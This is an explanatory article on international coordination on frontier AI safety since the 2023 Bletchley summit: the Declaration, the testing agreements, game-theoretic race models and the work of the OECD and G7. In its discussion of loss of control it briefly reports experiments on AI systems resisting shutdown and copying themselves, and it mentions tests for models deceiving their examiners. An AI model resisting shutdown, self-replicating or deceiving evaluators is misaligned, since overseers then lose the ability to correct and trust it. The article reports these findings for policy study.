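# International coordination on frontier AI safety since the 2023 summit

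## What did governments agree to do together at the 2023 summit?

Governments coordinate on frontier AI safety to understand and reduce the risks of the most capable AI models. Several international bodies already dealt with AI before the UK government hosted the first summit on the safety of these models, at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration.

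The countries present also backed an international scientific report on frontier AI, and a smaller group of governments agreed with the main AI companies on a plan for testing new models. Neither the Declaration nor the testing agreement was legally binding, according to the British technology news site UKTN (2023).

### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

British officials set out their terms before the event in an introductory guide, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). They defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. "General-purpose" means that one and the same model can write software, answer a medical question and draft a letter, where a narrow system does one task or a small set of them. (The officials kept a few narrow systems in scope too, since a specialised model can also have dangerous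 capabilities.)

This definition sets no fixed technical threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, so the frontier moves whenever somebody builds a better model. The promises governments made at Bletchley therefore also applied to models that nobody had yet built. In November 2023 the definition covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and its equivalents. By February 2026 leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

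The governments concentrated on two kinds of risk. One was misuse, in which someone deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm, for example in a cyber or biological attack. On the first day of the summit, a roundtable chaired by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne discussed this risk. The chair's summary, published in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), records the group's judgment that GPT-4 and its equivalents made such attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers, and that the risk would grow as models became more capable and easier to get hold of. The risk had grown by 2025, when several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). By then, criminal groups and state-linked attackers were also using AI in their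 cyber operations.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. It can happen without a malicious user. In the 2023 guide, officials referred only vaguely to risks from advanced AI that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions". Alignment means getting a system to pursue what people actually want. Bengio's team later gave a plainer definition, describing systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same wording and adds that people could also cause loss of control deliberately by releasing highly autonomous systems.

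The governments' 2023 Declaration put misuse and loss of control in the same sentence, but the evidence for the two differed then and still does. There are documented cases of misuse, while the evidence for loss of control consists of laboratory results and arguments about where the trend leads. At Bletchley, the roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, found the systems of the day fairly easy to control because they needed a human to prompt them, generally failed when asked to plan over time, and could do little in the physical world. The group did not think anyone could yet rule out that future models would threaten humanity's survival. In early 2026 Bengio's team still judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. By August the Singapore Consensus cited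 experiments on shutdown resistance and on systems that copy themselves, and described early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems were "an imminent concern".

### Why the UK called the summit

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* justified the meeting on the grounds that AI was developing extraordinarily fast and that, a week earlier, dozens of leading experts had warned it might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. "No one country can do this alone," Sunak said.

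The UK government was also open about its national interest in hosting the summit. In the same announcement, it ranked the UK third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, cited the sector's 50,000 jobs, and gave leaving the European Union as a reason the UK could act faster than others. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported hopes for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *UK to host world's first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Sri Lankan outlet Ada Derana, described the plan as part of Sunak's "often uphill battle" to show that the country still mattered after Brexit. The governments at Bletchley created neither the regulator nor the research centre, but the UK, as the first host, was able to choose the agenda.

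On 4 September the government published five objectives for the summit, which ministers also set out in a statement to the UK Parliament:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action;
2. a process for continuing international collaboration on frontier AI safety, including support for national and international frameworks;
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
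4. areas for joint safety research, including evaluations of what models can do and new standards;
5. a demonstration that safe development will let people use AI for good around the world.

A "shared understanding" is agreement among governments on what frontier AI can do, which harms are plausible and how strong the evidence is. Governments can share this understanding and still choose different policies. An "evaluation" is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work.

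The objectives do not cover bias and discrimination, misinformation or the mass automation of jobs. Officials wrote in the guide that they did not mean to minimise these harms. They reasoned that other forums were already addressing them, and named four: the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies; the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts; the Council of Europe, a human rights body that was then negotiating a treaty on AI; and the Hiroshima AI Process of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. National governments also had work under way. A summit for around 100 people (about 150 came) would have duplicated these efforts, whereas no forum yet focused mainly on misuse and loss of control.

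That division of labour is reasonable, but discussions at the two-day summit didn't fully follow it. One of the eight roundtables dealt with AI's effects on society, and its chair, Marietje Schaake of the Stanford Cyber Policy Institute, reported that frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Participants left with differing views on which risks should come first, and countries still disagree.

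### What the Bletchley Declaration commits states to

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, opens with AI's benefits and a long list of concerns that includes human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. On frontier AI, the governments wrote that substantial risks may come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about the chance that frontier systems would amplify disinformation. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

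This is strong language for a text that both the United States and China accepted, and it may be the most valuable part of the Declaration. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank called the Declaration a "statement of intent" and saw the gain from China's participation as a common language for discussing shared interests.

The governments agreed on an agenda with two parts. First, they would identify the AI safety risks that concern them all, build a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding of those risks, and keep it up to date as capabilities increase. Second, each country would build its own risk-based policies, collaborating with the others where appropriate. This second part would include more transparency from the companies that develop frontier AI, suitable evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and scientific and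 technical capacity within government. The governments said developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but did not require it.

To support the agenda, the governments resolved to back an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", which would include existing and new collaborations. They did not specify its members, budget or secretariat.

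The original participants, by region, were:

| Region | Countries and organisations |
|---|---|
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Kingdom; also the European Union |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| Americas | Brazil, Canada, Chile, the United States |
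| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |

New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

In the Declaration, governments promised to learn about frontier AI risks together but left each government to decide how to act on that knowledge. The text uses "as appropriate" three times, "where appropriate" twice, and "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" twice, though the position of these phrases matters more than their number. In the key sentence on frontier risks, the governments resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", so the qualifier applies only to acting. Similarly, the part of the agenda on shared science is unqualified, while in the part on policy the countries collaborate "as appropriate" and recognise that their approaches may differ.

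A state could keep to the Declaration whether it required a licence for every frontier model or relied on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no court or regulator can enforce. It could classify a model as high-risk when its neighbour considered the same model harmless, or have no risk classes, since the governments wrote only that a national approach "could include" them. The governments set no risk threshold, which is a level of capability or risk at which a government or developer must act. They also made no provision for verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The only date in the agenda is 2024, when the governments intended to meet again.

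These governments probably could not have agreed on a stricter text. The European Union was finishing a binding AI law, the United States had voluntary measures and an executive order, and China had its own governance framework. Some would have refused to sign a text that favoured one of these models. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), many participants affirmed that national systems can work together without being uniform. Because the text is so loose, a state can hardly break it, and outsiders can hardly show that a state has complied with it.

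### From the Declaration to a work plan

The roundtable on what the international community should do came closer to a programme. Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, chaired it, and the group named three priorities for the following 12 months:

- a shared understanding of what frontier AI can do and of the risks to global safety and human wellbeing;
- a coordinated approach to safety research and to evaluations of frontier models, including how governments apply the results;
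- partnerships to spread the benefits of AI in ways that narrow global inequalities.

These have less standing than the Declaration because no government signed them, and the UK published them as the chairs' account of a discussion, stating that they were not UK policy. They are still a useful standard for judging progress because they are specific and have a time limit, and because the first two match the two things the summit started.

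In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the British chair announced that the countries present had agreed to support an independent international scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, to lead it and promised to provide the secretariat. An advisory panel would include representatives of the countries at the summit and other partner countries. Mexico is on the list of countries in this statement but not on the one in the Bletchley Declaration.

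Bengio's group was given the deliberately narrow task of summarising existing research and identifying priorities for further work. It would publish before the next summit, do no new research, and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. As with the Declaration, leaving out recommendations meant that governments with incompatible policies could all support a description of the risks. The project grew into the International AI Safety Report, now in its second edition.

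Governments also agreed to work together on testing, but in a smaller group, which met on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records its conclusions. Ten countries took part (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), along with the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China was not on the list, and Reuters reported that its representatives did not take part in the second day's talks. Sunak described the partners as "like-minded governments". The split between a wide group that discusses risk and a narrower one that handles models and test results therefore dates from the first summit.

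Sunak argued for the plan by saying that until then only the companies that built new models had tested them for safety, and that they should not "mark their own homework" (UK government, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*). The participants accepted that the risks of new models should be assessed both before and after release, with particular attention to national security, public safety and harm to society. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations take place. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity, exchange staff, and work towards shared methods and, "in due course", shared standards. They also planned to pass test results to other countries where a model would be deployed.

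The statement on testing is weaker than the publicity around it. The Chair's Summary says countries and companies agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are ...". In the statement, the leaders "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and the governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest. They would share results only where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Each government's role covers models developed within its borders, under its own law. Most of the ten countries had no frontier developer, so the plan's value to them depended almost entirely on what the few countries with one chose to share. The statement does not require a company to hold back a model that performs badly in testing.

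The plan became more concrete when the UK and the US announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. The UK launched its institute at the summit, with the first task of having evaluations ready for the next generation of models. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on 1 November. Companies at the summit committed to letting the British institute test models before release.

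### The ideas that participants put off

Some of those present wanted more than this. The Chair's Summary lists eight "more ambitious policies" that participants discussed and agreed to take up again at the summits in South Korea and France:

- turning voluntary commitments into legal or regulatory duties in due course, with common international safety standards that people can measure scientifically;
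- presuming, in some circumstances, that a model is dangerous until its developer has proved it safe, with "gates" to pass before deployment, perhaps once a model reaches a certain capability threshold;
- government testing earlier in a model's life, including early in training, and new tools to forecast capabilities before training starts;
- standards for how often a system may fail or surprise its users, measured in a way that others can reproduce;
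- safety testing in the setting where people use the model, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure;
- what to do about open-source models, which might carry particular risks but might also promote innovation and transparency;
- action against the use of AI to interfere with elections;
- equity, so that the widest range of people benefit from AI and have protection from its harms.

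The first five items on the list would constrain developers, while the last three are closer to topics than to policies. The British chair recorded agreement on only one point, the need for common standards. The proof-of-safety idea would have changed the most, because developers would have to show that their models are not dangerous, whereas the testing statement has governments look for danger. That is hard to show when, as the Declaration's signatories admitted, nobody fully understands the models.

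Other proposals from the two days did not make the list. Teo's roundtable on loss of control had raised the possibility of greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", but noted that any such measure would depend on whether governments could stop bad actors from getting round it. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations, CSIS reported. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, wanted every significant incident caused by AI errors or misuse to be investigated. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, welcomed voluntary commitments but said they "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

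### Later summits in the series

- 21–22 May 2024, Seoul. South Korea and the UK were co-hosts, and the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* gives the theme as safety, innovation and inclusivity.
- 10–11 February 2025, Paris. France hosted and India co-chaired; the themes in the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) were public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.
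- 16–20 February 2026, New Delhi, by the dates in Digital India's *India–AI Impact Summit 2026*. India hosted, on the theme of People, Planet and Progress, as reported in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026).
- 21–22 June 2027, Geneva. Switzerland will host, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announces the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust".
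- 2028. The United Arab Emirates will host, according to Swissinfo (2026).

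## Why might each government acting alone not be enough?

Several arguments support Sunak's view that no country can deal with frontier AI alone, and they imply different kinds of cooperation.

### Four arguments for joint work

The simplest argument is that harm from AI can cross borders. A government can regulate developers on its own territory, but models developed abroad can also harm its citizens. According to the UK government's summaries of the Bletchley roundtables, participants noted that people can quickly deploy one country's system in another, and that nobody can withdraw an open model (one that anyone can download) after its release. If a model helps someone design a pathogen, the outbreak could spread beyond the country where the model was trained.

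The economist Scott Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) describes how Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret and the disease spread around the world within weeks. They had broken no reporting rule, because the international regulations at the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. A government that discovers a dangerous capability in a model could also keep it secret. This argument supports early warning and shared information more than it supports common rules.

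Knowledge about risk is also a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded. Once a researcher publishes a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its examiners, every government can use it. The government that funded the work bears the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) expect both companies and states to invest too little in safety for this reason. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety research has high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, which is the usual argument for public research grants. No international body can tax people to fund such grants, as a state can.

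Knowledge is a public good only if its owner shares it. A government can keep a test result secret or share it only with allies, which makes it what economists call a club good. So joint work has to pay for research that nobody would otherwise fund and persuade governments to share what they already know.

The third argument is that competition rewards haste. Countries may have to choose between advancing their own AI and adopting safety measures that slow it down, especially if they think others are not taking comparable measures (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Companies face the same choice. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a new version of its voluntary safety policy, which dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One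 executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This explanation is convenient for the company, but it is also what one would expect if the argument is right. Researchers mostly accept that competition undermines precautions. They disagree about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable, according to the literature review *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026).

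Finally, duplicating tests is expensive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that regulators of frontier AI need to watch only five to ten companies. If ten governments each develop the same biology test for the same models, nine of them are repeating work that few people have the skills to do. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that organisations that plan separately can end up with incompatible procedures and gaps that nobody covers. This is probably the weakest of the four arguments. Duplication wastes money, but a second test sometimes catches a mistake in the first, so the argument supports shared methods and some division of labour more than it supports a single tester.

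### Best effort, weakest effort and sum of efforts

How badly countries underfund a public good depends on how their efforts combine. Barrett distinguishes between goods that depend on the best single effort, those that depend on the weakest effort, and those that depend on the sum of efforts. AI safety includes goods of all three kinds.

With a best-effort good, the country that does most determines how much everyone gets. Barrett's example is the knowledge of how to make polio vaccines, which came from the United States and the whole world uses. If one country would gain more from such a good than it costs, that country will probably pay for it alone. If no single country would gain that much but all countries together would, they have to pool their money, as European governments did for CERN.

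A new method for making safeguards more reliable, or for detecting deception, is a best-effort good, meaning that one country's effort can supply it for everyone. Free-riding matters less here because a large AI power may fund the research for its own benefit, but it will choose research that suits its own needs. Barrett cites a finding that 10% of global health research money went to the diseases that make up 90% of the burden on the world's poorest people. By analogy, a country with a frontier developer has little reason to pay for safety tests in languages its own citizens don't speak.

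A weakest-effort good depends on the country that does least. Disease eradication is the standard example, since a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. By Barrett's figures, the smallpox campaign cost about $100 million over roughly ten years and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, yet it nearly failed. He also counts defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-effort good. In AI, the same is true of containment, which means protecting model files from theft, not releasing models with dangerous capabilities, and keeping autonomous systems under control. One careless state with a frontier model can undo everyone else's caution. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had security that would probably stop criminal groups or insiders from stealing a model. Careful countries therefore have a selfish reason to help the least careful one improve.

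For some goods, such as cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, only the total matters. Incident reports, defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks and the range of settings in which someone has tested a model all fit this description reasonably well. Each contribution helps a little, but each government stops when the benefit to itself no longer justifies doing more. When one country does more, others may also respond by doing less.

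The public-goods argument works best for outcomes that everyone recognises as beneficial, whatever their moral views, such as preventing an engineered pandemic. Rules on what a chatbot may say about politics do not meet that standard, even if somebody classes them as AI safety. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's later book on the subject, complains that Barrett stretched the idea to cover human rights and bans on cloning, where people disagree about what is good.

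### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also puts the argument about haste into mathematical form. In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

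Suppose n teams are racing and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally safe rival, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But lower safety also makes disaster more likely if it wins, and because each team wins one time in n, the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

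With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, the probability is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity between the two teams falls by half, the probability drops to zero. These figures are not forecasts, but they suggest that governments can reduce the danger by making defeat less painful, for instance through joint projects or shared benefits.

More information can also increase the danger. With the same two teams, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own capability, and it is also 67% if each team knows both teams' capabilities. If real races worked like this, governments that pooled their test results could make disaster more likely.

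Emery-Xu, Park and Trager dispute this in a summary of their model. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. When Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, openness about capabilities was the most dangerous option only if a lead in capability almost guaranteed winning. Otherwise, revealing capabilities was safer than keeping them private. They also let the losing side's carelessness contribute to a disaster, which raised the expected risk because each side received less of the benefit of its own caution. Barrett describes the same free-riding for goods that depend on a sum of efforts.

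Openness also helps in a newer model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate as safety research advances. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they "pace", meaning the leader waits for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The model is about profit-seeking firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The 2013 warning about information therefore seems to matter mainly in races where a small lead decides the outcome.

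### An invented example

A much simpler game, invented for illustration, also has three ranges of risk. Two governments each choose to be "careful" or "fast" with frontier AI. Leaving disasters aside, each gets 3 points if both are careful and 2 if both are fast. If they differ, the fast one gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Each loses 10 points in a disaster, whoever caused it. The probability of a disaster is p if both are fast, p/2 if one is, and 0 if neither is.

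The table gives one government's expected payoff, which is the payoff before any disaster minus 10 times the probability of disaster.

| Its own choice | The other is careful | The other is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | −5p |
| Fast | 4 − 5p | 2 − 10p |

If the other government is careful, fast is better when 4 − 5p is more than 3, so when p is below 0.2. If the other is fast, fast is better when 2 − 10p is more than −5p, so when p is below 0.4. This gives three cases:

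- Below 0.2, fast is always the better choice. Both governments go fast, although both would be better off careful. At p = 0.1 they get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 0.2 and 0.4, each should be careful only if the other is. At p = 0.3, a government with a careful partner gets 3 by being careful and 2.5 by going fast. With a fast partner it gets −1.5 by being careful and −1 by going fast.
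- Above 0.4, careful is always better, and neither government needs to trust the other.

The middle case is an assurance problem, also known as a trust dilemma or stag hunt. A government should be careful if it thinks the chance that the other government will be careful is greater than 2 − 5p, which is 75% at p = 0.25, 50% at p = 0.3 and 25% at p = 0.35.

Several authors think the real race is an assurance problem. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous that both sides would prefer mutual restraint to winning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a payoff table that gives 5 to each side if neither races and 3 to a side that races alone. The conclusion follows from those numbers, which the authors chose. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) openly describes the incentive to race as "argued, not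 derived". The thresholds in the invented example also depend on the chosen numbers, and fall from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.02 and 0.04 if the loss from a disaster is 100 instead of 10. Governments that agree on how likely a disaster is can therefore still disagree about what to do if they differ on how bad it would be.

### What a shared estimate of risk can change

Now suppose the two governments disagree about p, and the first believes it is 0.1 while the second believes it is 0.3. The first government goes fast whatever the second does. The second would be careful if the first were too, but if it knows what the first believes, it expects the first to go fast and does the same. If p really is 0.3, each gets −1, when both could have had 3 by being careful.

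If the more worried government instead believes that p is 0.5, it is careful whatever the other government does, and the sceptical government races ahead alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar outcome in a model of two rival states, where the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and the weaker state sees a chance to overtake. The cause in that model is unequal capability, whereas here it is only a difference of opinion, which better evidence could remove.

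If both governments agreed on an estimate of 0.5, each would be careful without any promise from the other. An agreed estimate of 0.3 makes mutual caution possible but does not guarantee it. Each government still has to believe that the other will probably be careful, which requires assurance such as inspections or published test results. If the agreed estimate is 0.1, the worried government joins the race, and the two would need to change the payoffs. At that estimate, a government gains 0.5 by going fast while the other is careful, so a reliable penalty of more than 0.5 for going fast would stop either government from abandoning mutual caution.

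The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out and paying developing countries that joined. Anomaly notes that those chemicals also had cheap substitutes. Countries that slow AI development may have no similar substitute to turn to.

No one knows how tempted states would be to cheat on an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers one guess: if the chance of catastrophe without coordination is about 10%, and states don't value victory much more than keeping what they have, a state would have to believe its odds of winning were at least 3 to 1 before cheating made sense.

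A vague estimate may not help much even if everyone shares it. The best evidence comes from laboratory games about climate change, in which players lose most of their money unless the group contributes enough to avoid crossing a danger threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg with groups of ten. Eighty percent of the groups avoided catastrophe when players knew that the threshold was 150, 40% did when players knew only that it lay between 145 and 155, and none did when the range was 140 to 160.

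Hurlstone and his co-authors then ran a ten-round version with 240 people in groups of six. With a known threshold of $120, 90% of groups contributed enough. When the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% reached the average of $120. When a warning halfway through narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, 70% reached it, though with ten groups per condition the improvement could be due to chance.

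Mengesha thinks frontier AI safety has the same weakness, because developers and governments disagree about where unacceptable risk begins. The comparison is loose, since the players were mostly students and were unsure only where the threshold was, while governments are also unsure whether a disaster is likely at all. But if ten people in a room could not cooperate when the threshold was somewhere between 140 and 160, a joint statement that AI could be very dangerous probably won't restrain a government that wants to develop it quickly.

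### Objections to joint work

Shared safety research may speed up capabilities. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and Blomquist and colleagues list this overlap among the main difficulties with treating safety as a global public good. Selective sharing partly addresses this, since incident reports, evidence of harm and evaluation results help a rival less than training methods do. But a detailed test for a dangerous skill can also serve as a guide to building it. Another reason to share safety research is that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. However, they treat safety and capability as separate, so the result may not hold if the same research advances both.

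International coordination could also be too slow. AI advances much faster than traditional policy cycles, as OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann pointed out in a discussion covered by Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, and a body that needs the consent of many governments could be slower than any one of them. Mengesha proposes that companies and governments file plans in advance stating what they would do if a given warning sign appeared, so that they would not begin negotiating in the middle of a crisis. Small groups are also quicker, and Barrett finds that they supply public goods more easily, because a threat to punish a country that cheats is more credible when fewer countries share the burden of carrying it out.

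A joint body could also fall under the influence of the companies it monitors. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the leading firms. To guard against this, Mengesha proposes an independent technical panel with rotating members. National regulators face the same risk, and it is perhaps greater where the leading developer is also a major employer and taxpayer. The risk is a good reason to limit a joint body's powers, but a weaker objection to a body that only gathers evidence.

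A joint assessment may spread the same error to every government, an objection that deserves more attention than it gets. In the invented example, suppose p is really 0.5 but a joint report leads both governments to believe it is 0.1. Both go fast, and the probability of disaster is 50%. If one of them had kept its own, correct estimate, it would have been careful and the probability would have been 25%. Scientists at Bletchley spoke of the need to focus but also of "spreading our bets given the uncertainty". Governments can do that by sharing data and methods while separate teams draw their own conclusions, and by publishing disagreements along with the majority view. This gives up some of the savings from joint testing and makes a single agreed estimate harder to reach. It is probably still worthwhile, since an estimate that several teams reached independently is also more persuasive.

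National law may suffice if only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models and they are based in a few countries, because those countries' laws could then cover nearly all the risk. Belfield favours international institutions but starts with domestic regulation, partly because frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and chips from a very concentrated supply chain. He concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread over many sites removed that bottleneck. But most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. They can restrict how people use a model at home, but not how a company abroad trains it.

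The two approaches also depend on each other. An international body cannot fine a company or search a data centre unless governments give it that power, so joint work usually takes effect through national law. A government will find it easier to pass and keep a strict law if it knows that its rivals have one too. National law would be enough on its own if every government with a frontier developer preferred caution whatever the others did. In the invented example, each would have to believe that p is above 0.4.

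## What have the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe contributed?

Joint work on AI usually takes effect through national law. Several international organisations were already helping governments write such laws before the Bletchley summit, and participants there wanted them to continue. According to the UK government's summary as chair, the UK and others looked to the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) for "detailed evidence and policy guidance". The G7 had just issued principles and a code of conduct, which participants expected to become a baseline for frontier AI developers. The Council of Europe was negotiating the first international treaty on AI.

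The OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe have since produced much of what participants hoped for, but most of it concerns AI in general. The G7's code is the clearest exception, but outsiders have to rely on companies' own accounts of how well they follow it.

### How the OECD works

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, including the United States, Japan and most of Western Europe, but not China or India. A council of all members makes the main decisions, normally by consensus. In a yearly update on its legal work, the OECD quotes an outside evaluation that praised its "consensus-based and non-binding standards".

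Such a standard is usually a recommendation. It has no legal force, but a government that adheres to one makes a political commitment, and the others expect it to try to carry out the recommendation (the legal news site JD Supra's *AI Watch*). Countries outside the OECD can adhere too. The OECD decides by consensus, which makes it hard to adopt anything a large member dislikes, so it is better suited to definitions, evidence and reporting forms than to restrictions on developers.

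Expert groups of officials, academics, company staff and campaigners prepare much of this material. Their papers do not bind governments. According to the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, the group on AI incidents had four co-chairs when it drew up a common form for reporting incidents.

### The AI Principles and the definition of an AI system

OECD ministers adopted the organisation's AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, on 22 May 2019. A month later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and India, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's (background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). China has therefore politically supported much of the same content without adhering to the OECD's text.

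By December 2023, eight non-members had also adhered: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine (OECD, 2024). With the European Union, the total reached 47 in May 2024.

Under the Principles, AI should respect human rights and democratic values, be understandable to people, and be robust, secure and safe, and somebody should be accountable for it. They also include recommendations to governments on matters such as research and skills. Ministers revised them in May 2024 because, according to the OECD (2024), general-purpose and generative AI had made it necessary to address safety, privacy, intellectual property and the integrity of information more directly.

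One change in the revised text relates to loss of control: mechanisms should exist for people to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. But this provision is qualified by "as appropriate" and covers every AI system, from spam filters to frontier models, so a government could not use it to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

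The OECD's definition of an AI system has probably had more practical effect. The organisation's council revised it on 8 November 2023, a week after the Bletchley summit. An AI system is now a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The 2019 version referred to "human-defined objectives", but the new one allows objectives to be explicit or implicit, which suits models whose goals emerge in training.

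The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both use close variants of this wording. A company that operates in several countries therefore has less need to check whether its product counts as AI in each, and regulators can compare their rules more easily. The definition does not distinguish frontier models from other AI systems, so the European Union had to add a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

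### Future risks and thresholds

Participants at Bletchley also welcomed the work of the OECD's expert group on AI Futures. In November 2024 the OECD published a paper, based on the group's work, that listed ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy priorities. The risks included more sophisticated cyberattacks, races between developers that leave too little investment in safety, and harm from systems whose objectives do not match what people want. These risks are close to those on the Bletchley agenda, but experts chose the list, and governments did not commit to acting on it.

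The OECD has also worked on risk thresholds, and asked the public for views on them in 2024. The clearest results so far come from companies' reports to the OECD, in which developers of highly capable models described capability thresholds at which they add safeguards (OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*). At the Seoul summit in 2024, several companies had promised to set such thresholds. Each company chooses its own, so one may add safeguards at a level of capability where a rival adds none.

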